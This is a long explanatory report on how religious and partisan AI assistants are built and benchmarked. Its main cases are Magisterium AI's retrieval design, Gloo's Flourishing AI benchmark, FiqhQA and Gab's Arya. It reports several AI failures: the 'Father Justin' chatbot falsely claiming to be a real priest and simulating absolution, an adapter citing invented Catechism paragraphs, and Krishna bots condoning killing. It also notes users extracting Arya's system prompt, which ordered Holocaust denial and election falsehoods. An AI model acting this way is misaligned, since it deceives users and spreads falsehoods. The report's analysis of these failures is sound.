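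christian-machine-intelligence's *RLCF ICMI-018 LoRA Adapters* contain five adapters for each of three short Christian grading guides. A judge used the guides to reward a Qwen model's answers. This method doesn't need a record of what Christians write or prefer, but the content of "Christian" then depends on whoever writes the guide.

An adapter trained on religious texts can learn how they sound without learning exactly what they say. For *scholastic llm sft v2*, a developer trained an adapter on the Catholic Catechism and works by Aquinas and Augustine. The developer warns that the adapter presents invented Catechism paragraph numbers as real. Retrieval is better for exact citations because it gives the model the passage itself.

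### Posters, upvotes and forum names

Social media data leaves out community members who don't post. Jiang and colleagues counted Twitter users as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. Only about 24% of the million active users in their sample met either condition. This method suits their aim of finding committed partisans. But a model trained on these users' tweets learns what "Republican" means to people who post often and follow politicians from only one party. Conservatives who want more government spending are probably rarer among these users than among Republican voters.

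Upvotes are also a weak guide to values because people upvote jokes, useful facts and good writing as well as opinions they share. Vote totals also hide factions. Suppose 70% of the voters in r/Conservative are populists who favor tariffs, 30% are libertarians who oppose them, and everyone upvotes only their own side. Comments supporting tariffs would always get more than twice as many upvotes as comments opposing them, so a method like ComPO's would teach the model that the forum's members favor tariffs. The model's version of what "conservative" means there would leave out the libertarians. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume uniform preferences within each community because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes.

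CommunityBench is meant to capture disagreement within a forum, but Reddit's public data gives only a comment's net score, upvotes minus downvotes. A score of +5 could come from 10 votes for and 5 against, or from 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimate the missing votes from the net score and the share of upvotes on the whole post. Two comments under the same post with the same net score therefore get the same estimate, even if nearly everyone upvoted one and the other divided voters about evenly.

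A forum's users may not share an outlook. Many of the subreddits in ComPO are about a subject, such as personal finance, and their users may have little else in common. Even when a forum's name is a political or religious label, the data represents only the people who used that forum while the researchers were collecting it. ComPO's data ends in April 2023, and a forum's users and moderators change over time.

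For many online subcultures, a forum's users may still be the fairest reference group available, but a church has other authorities. The pope and most American Catholics, for example, disagree about contraception. The regulars of a Catholic forum may be more devout than most Catholics, and they could side with either. A model trained on their upvotes would present their answer as the Catholic one.

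## Religious assistants that answer from approved texts

A church that doesn't want a forum's regular users to define its teaching can use retrieval, in which a general model answers from a library of approved texts. The operator can correct the assistant by adding or removing texts, and readers can check an answer against the passage it cites.

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, is one of the better documented examples. Longbeard, a for-profit company founded by the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in July 2023. The name comes from the magisterium, the teaching authority that Catholics attribute to the pope and bishops.

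### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether a state may execute a murderer. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, wrote that killing a dangerous wrongdoer could be "praiseworthy and advantageous". In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, to call the death penalty "inadmissible". The answer depends on which of these texts the software finds and how the model interprets them.

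In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What is Catholic AI?*, Sanders says the library began with about 600 documents, including the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law. Users soon asked what the Church would say about their own lives, and the system handled these questions so badly that Longbeard considered shutting it down. Instead, the company added papal homilies and audience addresses, in which popes apply doctrine to ordinary situations. Sanders says these made a huge difference. The library now also includes works by theologians and saints. By June 2026 it had grown to more than 32,000 texts, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026), and a single text can be a whole book.

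The assistant then searches its texts for passages relevant to the question. In a typical system, as The System Design Newsletter outlines, software splits the documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It also turns the question into an embedding and looks for the passages nearest to it. Other systems search by keyword. SJSU Library's *How It Works* describes a university research assistant in which a language model first rewrites the question as a keyword query.

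The nearest passage isn't always the best one, so a developer may rank the results again. One simple way is

score = relevance + a × authority + b × recency

In the invented example below, official teaching earns 0.10 for authority and the current version of a text earns 0.05 for recency.

| Passage | Relevance | Authority | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
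| Catechism, 1997 wording | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Catechism, 2018 wording | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

If the model receives only two passages, ranking by relevance alone would give it Aquinas and the 1997 Catechism, which allowed execution where nothing else could protect lives. The model would probably answer that the state may sometimes execute a murderer. With the bonuses, the 2018 wording comes first, but the 1997 wording is still the second passage. The developer would have to remove the old version or mark it as superseded, and a historian asking what the Church taught in 1997 would then need some way to retrieve it.

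Finally, the model writes an answer, and Magisterium AI adds references that link to the documents. Ang (2025), a theologian at a pontifical university in Rome, tested it on almost this question in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, asking how to reconcile Aquinas with the revised Catechism. The answer cited the development of doctrine and the other ways modern states have to keep the public safe.

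ChatGPT and Truthly, another Catholic app, gave comparable answers, though Ang found Magisterium AI's more structured and comprehensive. Google's Gemini declined to answer. The question is famous, so a general model may be able to give the Catholic position without the library, which mainly adds sources that the reader can check. Ang also asked how to reconcile the two texts, which implies that they can be reconciled and invites agreement.

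Use of the chatbot has grown, though all the available figures come from Longbeard. By 28 April 2025, about 510,000 people had tried it and sent 2.06 million prompts, or roughly four each. In July 2025 the company claimed up to 100,000 monthly users, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). Forbes' *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* reports that Sanders now claims to have reached millions of people in 190 countries. None of these figures measures how many people regularly rely on it for religious guidance.

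### What the general model still contributes

The general model still interprets the retrieved texts and fills gaps in them, as another of Ang's tests shows. Church law reserves ordination to bishops, yet three fifteenth-century popes allowed certain abbots, who were only priests, to ordain their own monks. Ang described these cases and asked who has the authority to ordain. Magisterium AI answered that such exceptions often met the needs of monasteries when no bishop was directly involved. This explanation is plausible, but the only source cited, the Code of Canon Law, doesn't support it. The model may have drawn it from its earlier training.

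ChatGPT did worse, answering that an ordination by such an abbot would be invalid. Ang points out that the Church has never declared these ordinations invalid. Magisterium AI avoided that mistake, but a user who saw its citation could easily assume that the source covered the whole answer.

Magisterium AI may not answer only from its approved library. When Ang asked it in May 2025 whether Catholics should watch the film *Conclave*, the answer drew largely on web search results. Sanders said in a December 2025 lecture that the system does not search the open internet, but Longbeard may have changed it in between.

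The answers also depend on the general model. Sanders says an early Google model refused to answer some questions about Church teaching, so Longbeard abandoned it. The company has also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and later versions of Gemini. In the interview he said the service ran on an open-weight model, but Forbes more recently named Gemini and GPT. A company can keep the same Catholic library and still get different answers, or no answer, after a supplier updates its model.

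### Which source takes priority

Many users want more control over the library. Ang had access to over 350 responses to Longbeard's feedback form, and more than 11% of the feedback concerned the database, more than any other category. Some users wanted to limit an answer to particular documents. Naming a document in the prompt worked in one of Ang's tests, where a question about a text by Pope John Paul II produced an answer based only on that text.

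Excluding a document was harder. Ang told Magisterium AI to explain blessings without using *Fiducia Supplicans*, a 2023 Vatican declaration that lets priests give informal blessings to same-sex couples. The system cited it anyway, even in its slower reasoning mode. Naming the document may have made the search more likely to find it. Filtering it out before the search would be more reliable than telling the model not to use it.

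Whether users should have such a filter is a harder question. A scholar comparing older views of blessings has good reason to filter out the declaration, but someone who simply dislikes it could do the same to get a partial answer that looks like complete Catholic teaching. The system could allow both uses if it listed the excluded documents beside the answer.

Ang also wants the system to rank its sources by three criteria. The first is recency, so that a revised law takes precedence over the one it replaced. The second is authority, which can outweigh recency and would often place Aquinas above later theologians. An academic had warned that the system would favour modern documents because many older ones, especially in Latin, were not yet in the library. Ang considers this a fair concern.

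The third criterion is form, meaning how a text expresses its point. In 2023 a user asked why women cannot be ordained, and Magisterium AI cited a passage attributed to Aquinas that places women in a "state of subjection". Longbeard fixed this, and by May 2025 the same question produced the same conclusion, now based on the Catechism and a letter by John Paul II. Ang calls the old answer antiquated and theologically inadequate, but it was a real argument from the tradition, and someone studying the history of the teaching would need to see it. Removing it from an ordinary answer is therefore an editorial decision about how the Church should explain itself, even if a sensible one.

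### How much a central teaching office helps

A central teaching office makes a religion easier to encode because it tells a developer which texts are official, which replace others, and whom to ask about a doubtful case. Catholic teaching also has degrees of authority. Some definitions require the assent of faith, while other official teaching requires only what canon law calls "religious submission of the intellect and will".

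But software can't determine these degrees of authority from a document's title alone. The solemn documents of the Second Vatican Council, for example, contain statements that are not infallible. Ang argues that a pope could in principle define a doctrine during an in-flight press conference. One user had asked Longbeard to leave such interviews out of the library. A more accurate system would label individual statements by authority, but theologians would have to make a great many judgements.

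Contraception clearly shows the advantage of having a teaching office. Most American Catholics reject the official teaching on it, but an assistant that is presented as reporting that teaching can state it correctly without surveying Catholics' opinions.

The death penalty is a harder case because the Church's teaching changed. The Catechism now rejects the death penalty, and the Vatican presents this revision as a development of earlier teaching. Some Catholic thinkers, such as the philosopher Edward Feser, argue that the Church can't condemn execution in all cases without contradicting scripture and its own past teaching. An assistant can report the current position accurately and still mislead users if it implies that Catholics agree on how to explain the change.

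Questions about blessings for same-sex couples are harder still. After the Vatican issued the declaration *Fiducia Supplicans*, Africa's bishops announced that they would not offer such blessings in their churches, and the Vatican allowed for local differences in applying it. If a Catholic asks whether her priest can bless a same-sex couple, the answer may therefore depend on where she lives. A central office makes the official text easier to identify, but some choices about what to tell her remain.

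The Vatican also doesn't run Magisterium AI. Longbeard controls the library, although users can suggest documents. Sanders has tried to distinguish the product from the authority it is named after. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* quotes his reply to a critic, "The AI is not the Magisterium", and compares the system to a law library rather than a judge. The comparison is only partly right, because a law library only provides the books, while Magisterium AI also chooses the passages and writes the conclusion.

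### Traditions without one teaching office

Sunni Muslims have no equivalent of the pope, and their four main schools of law disagree on many practical matters. For example, Muslims wash before prayer and must wash again if something breaks their ritual purity. The Shafi'i school requires a man to wash again if he touches his wife's skin, but the Hanafi school doesn't require it for touch alone. An assistant that retrieves a Shafi'i manual and one that retrieves a Hanafi manual can both quote their sources accurately and give opposite instructions.

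Ansari, an open-source assistant started by the engineer Waleed Kadous, handles this partly through its choice of texts. Besides the Qur'an and hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), it searches an encyclopedia of Islamic law, published by Kuwait's government, that sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools. The encyclopedia helps Ansari present the range of Sunni opinion, but a user who wants to know whether to wash still has to say which school she follows. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, listing every school's answer is Overton pluralism, and answering from the user's own school is steerable pluralism.

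Fanar is a general-purpose Arabic assistant from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. When it detects a question about Islam, it retrieves passages from a collection of Islamic sources that its developers assembled. The developers therefore decide both which questions count as religious and which sources can answer them. A user who asks about bank interest might get financial advice or a religious prohibition, depending on whether the system treats the question as religious.

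Even when no single office has authority over a whole religion, its teachings can be easier to encode for users who share an authority. Many Shia Muslims, for example, follow the rulings of a particular living scholar, who often publishes them as numbered answers. A library of one scholar's rulings could serve his followers better than an encyclopedia of Sunni law.

Developers of Jewish assistants face a similar choice. Virtual Havruta, a study tool, retrieves passages from Sefaria, a large free library of Jewish texts. Many of these texts preserve the losing side of a dispute, which suits a study tool better than one that issues rulings. Jewish movements also disagree on modern questions. Orthodox authorities forbid driving on the Sabbath, but in 1950 a committee of the Conservative movement permitted driving to synagogue. Ancient texts don't mention cars, so if an assistant searched only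 those texts, its answer would come from the general model.

Researchers at Kyoto University used a narrower source for BuddhaBot, whose first version answered from the *Sutta Nipata*, an early Buddhist scripture. A small library makes mistakes easier to find, but this one favours one part of the tradition, since most Japanese Buddhist schools give a central place to later scriptures. A later version, BuddhaBot Plus, uses ChatGPT to explain the scripture, which makes the answers more useful but reintroduces the general model's interpretation.

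### Chatbots that speak as a priest or a god

An assistant can also mislead people by claiming an authority that its approved texts cannot give it. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched "Father Justin", a chatbot that looked like a priest. It told users that it was a real priest, and it simulated hearing confession and granting absolution, which only a priest can do. It told one user that a baby could be baptised with Gatorade in an emergency, although the Church requires water. Within days Catholic Answers dropped the title and the clerical clothes, and presented the character as a lay theologian called Justin.

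This response dealt with the false claim to be a priest but couldn't by itself prevent another wrong answer about baptism. Operators need to test both whether a chatbot states doctrine correctly and what it does when a user treats it as a priest.

Several Hindu chatbots have answered in the voice of the god Krishna, using the *Bhagavad Gita*, a scripture in which Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that it is his duty to fight. Independent programmers built some of them within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In 2023 journalists at *Rest of World* found that some told users killing could be acceptable if it was their duty. Many Hindus read the battle as an allegory or limit the advice to Arjuna's situation. If a chatbot's library contains the scripture without its commentaries, how literally the answer applies that advice depends on the model, and answering as Krishna makes the result sound like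 a divine command.

### Ephrem, a model trained for Catholic use

Longbeard now plans to substitute its own judgement for some of the general model's. Its next product, Ephrem, is due in 2027. ThePrint describes Magisterium AI as mainly a tool for research and teaching, and Ephrem as a personal spiritual companion that will suggest prayers, readings and saints. Sanders calls Ephrem a saint in your pocket, a description that could cause some of the same confusion as Father Justin.

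Sanders gives two main reasons for training a model from scratch. He believes a company can't fully align a model someone else has trained, because the model has already absorbed many competing values. He also found that fine-tuning an existing model failed on unusual questions. His experience doesn't rule out fine-tuning for a church, and the interview gives no test results for comparing the methods.

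An early version, Ephrem 2, was small by current standards, with 3 billion weights. Sanders says it scored higher than comparable models on Longbeard's own measure of faithfulness to Church teaching but was weak at reasoning and in languages other than English. To improve these skills, the company had to add general text from outside the Catholic collection. The company then tried to train the model to take its knowledge from the Catholic material and only its language skills from the rest. Sanders calls this process messy, and it brings back part of the problem he wanted to avoid.

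He planned to run the next version alongside the existing system, starting with a share of the less common questions. Keeping retrieval would let users keep checking citations, which matters more as the questions become more personal. No Church document specifies which saint a grieving widower should read about or which habit he should give up. Ephrem's advice on these matters will depend heavily on the examples and judges Longbeard chooses to train it, and will be harder to check than a quotation from the Catechism.

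## Benchmarks that score models on Christian and Islamic values

Longbeard used its own measure to test Ephrem 2's faithfulness to Church teaching, so outsiders can't easily check the result or compare it with results for other companies' models. A benchmark makes such comparisons easier by asking many models the same questions and scoring every answer the same way. But to score answers on Christian values, someone has to specify what counts as a Christian answer, and Christians disagree about that.

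### How Gloo's benchmark works

Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and other religious organisations, published its Flourishing AI benchmark in July 2025. The benchmark scores models on seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. In December 2025 the company added a Christian version. The Gloo employees who developed it describe its method in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026). Both versions now use the same 807 questions. About 43% have a fixed correct answer, and the rest are open questions of the kind people ask when they want advice.

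Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, grade the open answers. For each dimension, Gloo tells the judge to act as an expert in that field. The Christian version makes each expert a Christian and changes the rubric to reward biblical grounding, theological coherence and moral clarity.

A model receives three scores in each dimension:

- **Objective:** how often it gets the fixed-answer questions right.
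- **Subjective:** how well its open answers to that dimension's questions meet the rubric.
- **Tangential:** how well its answers to other dimensions' questions do when the judge considers them relevant. The faith judge might grade an answer about debt, for example.

Gloo combines these scores with a geometric mean, and then combines the seven dimensions in the same way:

overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

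If a model scores 80 in six dimensions and 20 in faith, its ordinary average is 71.4, but its geometric mean is (80⁶ × 20)^(1/7), or about 65.6. If it scored 0 in faith, its overall score would be 0. Skytland and colleagues chose the geometric mean because they believe a good life needs all seven dimensions together, so health and money can't make up for a lack of faith.

Using a geometric mean lowers the faith score more than the overall score. December's average Christian scores in the seven dimensions have an ordinary mean of 62.1 and a geometric mean of 61.4. But a model that scored 90 on objective questions, 60 on subjective and 20 on tangential would get 47.6 in faith, compared with an ordinary mean of 56.7. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* (2025), tangential faith scores ranged only from 18 to 39, so models lost many of their faith points on questions mainly about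 something else.

### What the judges reward

In one sample question, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer calls forgiveness a tool for the user's healing and suggests journaling, therapy and time. This answer scores well in the general version but badly in the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral duty. The published evaluation also faults it for not mentioning reconciliation, although the answer mentions it. A higher-scoring answer cites the Bible's instruction to forgive as God has forgiven, and recommends prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

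The user never mentions being a Christian, and Gloo doesn't instruct the models to answer as Christians, so the benchmark measures how much Christian content a model includes without being asked. Skytland and colleagues write that an answer can score well without quoting the Bible, yet the evaluation of the first answer counts the lack of Scripture as a fault. Gloo also criticised an answer to "How can I get back to being productive?" for leaving out confession and self-sacrificial love. Many Christians who asked that question would probably be surprised to get advice about confession in reply.

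Answers that present several views can lose points. When Gloo asked models why God allows suffering, one described several philosophical positions and scored low because it didn't connect them to core Christian beliefs. Sorensen and colleagues would call this approach Overton pluralism, and a user whose religion is unknown might well prefer it.

### Scores in December and June

In December 2025, 20 models averaged 78 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. Every model scored lower on the Christian version, by 10 to 22 points. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, covers 36 models and gives the averages for both dates.

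| Dimension | General, December | Christian, December | General, June | Christian, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 | 80 | 50 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | 74 | 59 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | 84 | 72 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | 84 | 75 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| Health | 80 | 75 | 81 | 75 |

The 31-point fall in the faith score accounts for only about five points of December's 17-point overall fall. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to "procedural secularism", meaning that they avoid religious claims, put individual choice first and rely on the language of therapy. The sample answers support this description. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because almost any rubric with requirements the model wasn't told about would lower its score. A Buddhist or Muslim rubric might produce a similar fall, but Skytland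 and colleagues leave versions for other traditions to future work.

Alibaba's Qwen3 ranked first in December with 70. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss 120B followed with 68, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored 60. By June, Qwen3 had dropped to 65, and GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 led with 78. The gap between the two versions of the benchmark had narrowed in every dimension except health. Gloo thinks this was probably mainly because the list of models changed, since Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which had the largest falls in December, were no longer available.

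Small differences between models' scores probably mean little. Gloo compares five models that it tested in both December and June, and none of their Christian scores moved by more than five points. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.2, which Gloo describes as new in June, although December's ranking includes it with a score of 66. Its Christian score had risen 12 points by June, while its general score went from 83 to 82.

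The June report contains other signs of instability. GPT-5.1's accuracy on fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83% to 37% in the general version, which is hard to believe if the model didn't change. The faith judge also rated 39% of gpt-oss 120B's answers from other dimensions as relevant, up from 24%. Gloo doesn't know why, but notes that the judge models may have changed. Since gpt-oss's open weights stay the same, a change in the judge or the test settings seems more likely than a change in the model.

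Skytland and colleagues checked the grading by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as judges, and the two mostly ranked models alike. This check can't detect a bias that both judges share, such as one toward answers from other OpenAI models. OpenAI's models averaged about 64 in December's Christian version, while the others averaged about 60, and OpenAI's models took the top places in June. Either better answers or a shared bias could explain these results.

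### Gloo's own models

Gloo sells "values-aligned" models, so it profits if churches conclude that ordinary models are inadequate. In December its own tuned models scored between 72 and 85 in the faith dimension, compared with 30 to 59 for the others. Gloo's leader, former Intel head Pat Gelsinger, claimed that no other model came close to the company's flagship, according to The Star's *China's Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models*. Gloo had gone public a month earlier at a valuation of $586 million.

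Gloo's lead over other companies is weak evidence that its models give better Christian guidance, because Gloo wrote the rubric, has access to all the questions and trained its models toward a Christian worldview of its own choosing. Its interest in the result doesn't make the figures false, and its sample answers show a real difference in how models give advice. But outsiders can't tell whether the models reason well about Christian life or have learned phrases that the judges reward, because Gloo hasn't released the full question set or the answers. Qualified researchers can ask for the rubric and redacted questions.

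TrueCatholic AI, which makes Catholic software, has the same conflict of interest but is more open about its test. Its *Catholic Faithfulness Index* (2026) ranks the company's own chatbot, which the company discloses on the leaderboard. The company publishes every question, rubric and penalty formula, so anyone can repeat the test or object to a particular rule.

### Which Christians the rubric represents

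Skytland and colleagues base their definition of "Christian" on the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches accept. The creed sets out beliefs about God and Christ but says almost nothing about how to manage money or choose a career. The rubric therefore adds moral commitments that its designers regard as shared:

- Human dignity comes from being made in God's image.
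- Life should be directed toward love of God and neighbour.
- People grow morally through virtue, responsibility and repentance.
- Suffering can have moral or spiritual meaning.
- Money and health are things that God entrusts to people.

Most churches would accept this list, but it leaves much open to interpretation. Some Pentecostal preachers teach that God rewards faith with wealth, while Franciscan friars take a vow of poverty. Both can say their money belongs to God, so a judge has to decide which advice counts as faithful.

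Gloo convened a panel of theologians, pastors, psychologists and ethicists with Biblica, which translates and publishes the Bible. Skytland and colleagues don't name the panel's members or their churches. The panel reviewed the questions and the fixed answers, but not the models' open answers. Skytland and colleagues plan to include theologians and pastors in the grading in later versions. It is therefore unclear whether a Catholic priest or a Baptist minister would agree with how GPT-4o portrays a Christian expert.

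The benchmark also excludes the questions on which churches disagree most, namely the sacraments, church government, details about the end of the world, and political or "culture-war" issues. This makes a shared rubric possible, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test models on many of the issues that divide Christians. Christians who accept the same creed may give opposite advice to a mother of small children who asks whether she should work full time, and a high score doesn't indicate which advice a model would give.

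### The Gospel Coalition's theological standard

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network in the Reformed Protestant tradition, is more explicit about its theology. For its *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven scholars edited the rubrics and graded by hand seven AI services' answers to seven questions that people often google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?" A score of 65 or more means an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, and at 80 or more it also reflects the network's own Foundation Documents and historic Protestant confessions.

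Scores above 65 therefore partly measure how Protestant an answer is. A Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" could agree with every line of the creed and still score below 80, because Catholics and Protestants have long disagreed about the roles of faith and works in salvation. None of the seven scholars represents a Catholic or Orthodox institution.

In the summary of *AI Christian Benchmark*, Graham (2025) reports average scores of 64 for DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity, 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 59 for GPT-4o, 52 for Grok 4, 50 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for a Llama model. Although the highest average was 64, The Gospel Coalition describes the top two services' answers as broadly consistent with the creed. DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 appear in the same order in Gloo's December ranking. This is limited evidence that both tests measure something similar, because The Gospel Coalition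 used a small version of DeepSeek R1 built on Qwen3.

The Gospel Coalition also judges whether an answer would lead a reader toward Christianity. It found Gemini's answers fairly consistent with the creed but criticised them for including Muslim, Jewish and atheist views, which could make Christianity look like one option among many. Including those views could be reasonable when the reader's religion is unknown.

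The network recommends that a model answer from the tradition a question seems to be about, then ask whether the user wanted another perspective. This works well for "What is the gospel?", which uses a Christian term. It is harder to apply to "Does God exist?", or to "Who is Jesus?", since Muslims honour Jesus as a prophet.

*When AI Is Your Pastor* uses 120 scenarios that separate questions about core beliefs from questions on which faithful Christian traditions disagree. They also include pastoral situations where safety and referral to a person matter more than a complete theological answer. Gloo's single rubric doesn't make these distinctions.

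### When neutrality is the standard

Researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities created the AllFaith Benchmark, which counts favoring any religion as a fault. One test prompts models for advice about converting between 14 religious and non-religious positions. CEFE-AI's *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports 3,640 answers from 20 models, which matches one answer per model for each of the 182 possible conversions.

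According to Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism*, models responded favourably to joining Catholicism in 61% of cases and evangelical Protestantism in 33%. The figure was 70% for agnosticism, 32% for Sunni Islam and 3.1% for Jehovah's Witnesses. An average for "Christianity" would hide the difference between Catholicism and evangelical Protestantism.

A second test counts how often models mention religion when they answer everyday ethical questions. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, most respondents expected religious perspectives in such answers, but the models usually left them out. This agrees with Gloo's finding that models avoid religion. However, an answer that set out the views of several faiths would do well on this test and might do badly under Gloo's rubric. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers want models to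 recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants a religious perspective.

Companies can also use a neutrality score for marketing. Aligned AI (2026) announced that its assistant was the least biased of all the models tested. According to the disclaimer, the assistant's evaluation and the consortium's leaderboard came from separate runs, which can produce different scores.

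### Islamic law and its schools

A test of Islamic law has to specify whose ruling counts as correct. FiqhQA, which Farah Atif and colleagues published in 2025, specifies the rulings of each of the four main Sunni schools, in English and Arabic. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, while Gemini and Fanar were better at declining to answer when they might be wrong. Accuracy varied between the schools, and all the models did worse in Arabic.

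Separate scores for each school can reveal a mistake that a single score would hide. For example, a model that always gave the Shafi'i rule on washing before prayer would sometimes get the Hanafi rule wrong. But FiqhQA's four schools are all Sunni, so a high score doesn't show that a model knows Shia law.

In 2025, Abdessalam Bouchekif and colleagues tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Islamic inheritance law, which seem easier to score because the answers are fractions of an estate. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored above 90%, while several others, including Fanar, scored below 50%. However, the correct fraction can depend on the school of law. If a man leaves only a daughter and a brother, Sunni law gives the daughter half and the brother the rest, whereas the main Shia school gives the daughter everything. Unless the question names a school, one of these correct answers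 will be marked wrong.

These benchmarks test whether a model knows the rulings, so they are closer to a law exam than to Gloo's rubric. A model could pass them and still give a Muslim user secular advice about grief or debt.

### How models describe Sunni and Shia Muslims

A model can also answer questions about Islamic law correctly and still favor negative descriptions of Muslims. *Mind the Gap* tested for this kind of bias with IndiBias, a test of stereotypes about Indian groups. The researchers showed models positive and negative scenarios about religious groups and asked which were more plausible. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and subtracted each group's positive rating from its negative one. A result above zero means the model rated negative descriptions of the group as more plausible.

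For GPT-4o mini, the difference was highest for Shia Muslims (+28.9) and Sunni Muslims (+23.3). It was also positive for two small minorities, Jains (+16.8) and Parsis (+16.5), but negative for Hindus (−13.0) and Christians (−5.0). The researchers describe the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as broadly similar. They suggest that the pattern reflects stereotypes in online text and the uneven representation of communities.

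The effect may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. On the usual chess rating scale, a player with a 29-point advantage wins only about 54% of the time. Both models are also old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Among other Muslim groups, the difference was −10.1 for Sufis, who follow Islam's mystical tradition, and −1.2 for Bohras, a trading community from western India. Most Bohras are Shia and many Sufis are Sunni, so the result for the same people could change with the name used. A tester who used only the word "Sufi" might conclude that GPT-4o mini responds favourably to Muslims.

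The researchers also compared models with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. On the fit score, GPT-4o mini reached 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini showed a similar drop. But on two measures that ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4o mini did about as well on religious questions as on non-religious ones, and Gemini did slightly better on the religious ones. This comparison therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that popular models "consistently fail" to represent religious views.

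### Choosing a model by its score

Gloo tests models without a Christian system prompt, though a church that builds its own assistant will usually write one. Skytland and colleagues say it is an open question whether telling a model to "respond from a Christian perspective" would raise its score. The Gospel Coalition claims that every service it tested could earn full marks if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition. Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models for the next edition of The Gospel Coalition's benchmark, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, and found that ethics scores changed significantly when a question included words such as "according to Christianity".

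A church that will give a model clear instructions therefore needn't rule it out because of a low score on Gloo's benchmark. The score is more useful for predicting how a general chatbot responds when a user asks for advice without mentioning religion. A high score means the model often brings in Christian ideas unprompted, at least in a form that GPT-4o recognises.

A score on Gloo's benchmark can't show that a model follows a particular church's teaching. The benchmark excludes the sacraments, so a Catholic parish can't learn from the score whether a model can correctly state who may receive communion. Each test also covers only a single question and answer, and Skytland and colleagues warn against applying the results to pastoral care without human oversight. The parish would learn more by having its priest grade a few dozen answers that the model gives under the parish's own system prompt.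 A Baptist minister would probably grade some of those answers differently.

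## Chatbots built for one political side

A political group can build a chatbot much as a church does, by giving a general model a system prompt, further training or a restricted list of sources. Most documented examples come from the American right, where many people think ordinary chatbots favour the left.

In early 2023, the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune an OpenAI model until it gave right-leaning answers, and called the result RightWingGPT. He has since measured political bias in AI for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. For a later version of the model, he used articles from *National Review* and *The American Conservative*, along with writing by Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Sowell defends free markets, while Scruton defended tradition and national loyalty, so the choice of texts affected how much weight each school of conservatism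 received.

Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a model called Arya that it says was "built with Christian values and conservative principles". In 2024 *WIRED* reported that users had got an early version to reveal its system prompt, which contained instructions to believe that the Holocaust narrative was exaggerated, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 election had been rigged. Many conservatives would reject all three claims, but a user who saw only the word "conservative" in the marketing couldn't have known that the prompt contained them.

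Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, took a different approach with Truth Search. The assistant runs on Perplexity, a commercial search engine that writes answers from web pages. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Truth Search seems to differ from Perplexity mainly in its sources, since it cited the same handful of mostly conservative outlets whatever the question. Asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on broadcasting, two on education, and others on Trump at the United Nations, a congressional committee and the Chinese Communist Party. With so little relevant material, the general model probably supplied most of the answer.

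Grok is harder to classify. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, presents it as a "truth-seeking" assistant for everyone, not as a conservative one. But Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots and has publicly promised to change answers he disliked.

Few comparable products from left-wing, feminist or party organisations are documented. Rozado made LeftWingGPT as a research demonstration, using text from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*. The group Feminist Internet released a chatbot called F'xa in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, to teach people about bias in AI. Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022, has a chatbot as its figurehead, but the artists behind it used texts from many fringe parties rather than one side's platform. Perhaps left-wing groups see less need for their own chatbots because ordinary ones already lean their way. They may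 also have built some that nobody has studied.

### How Grok's answers changed

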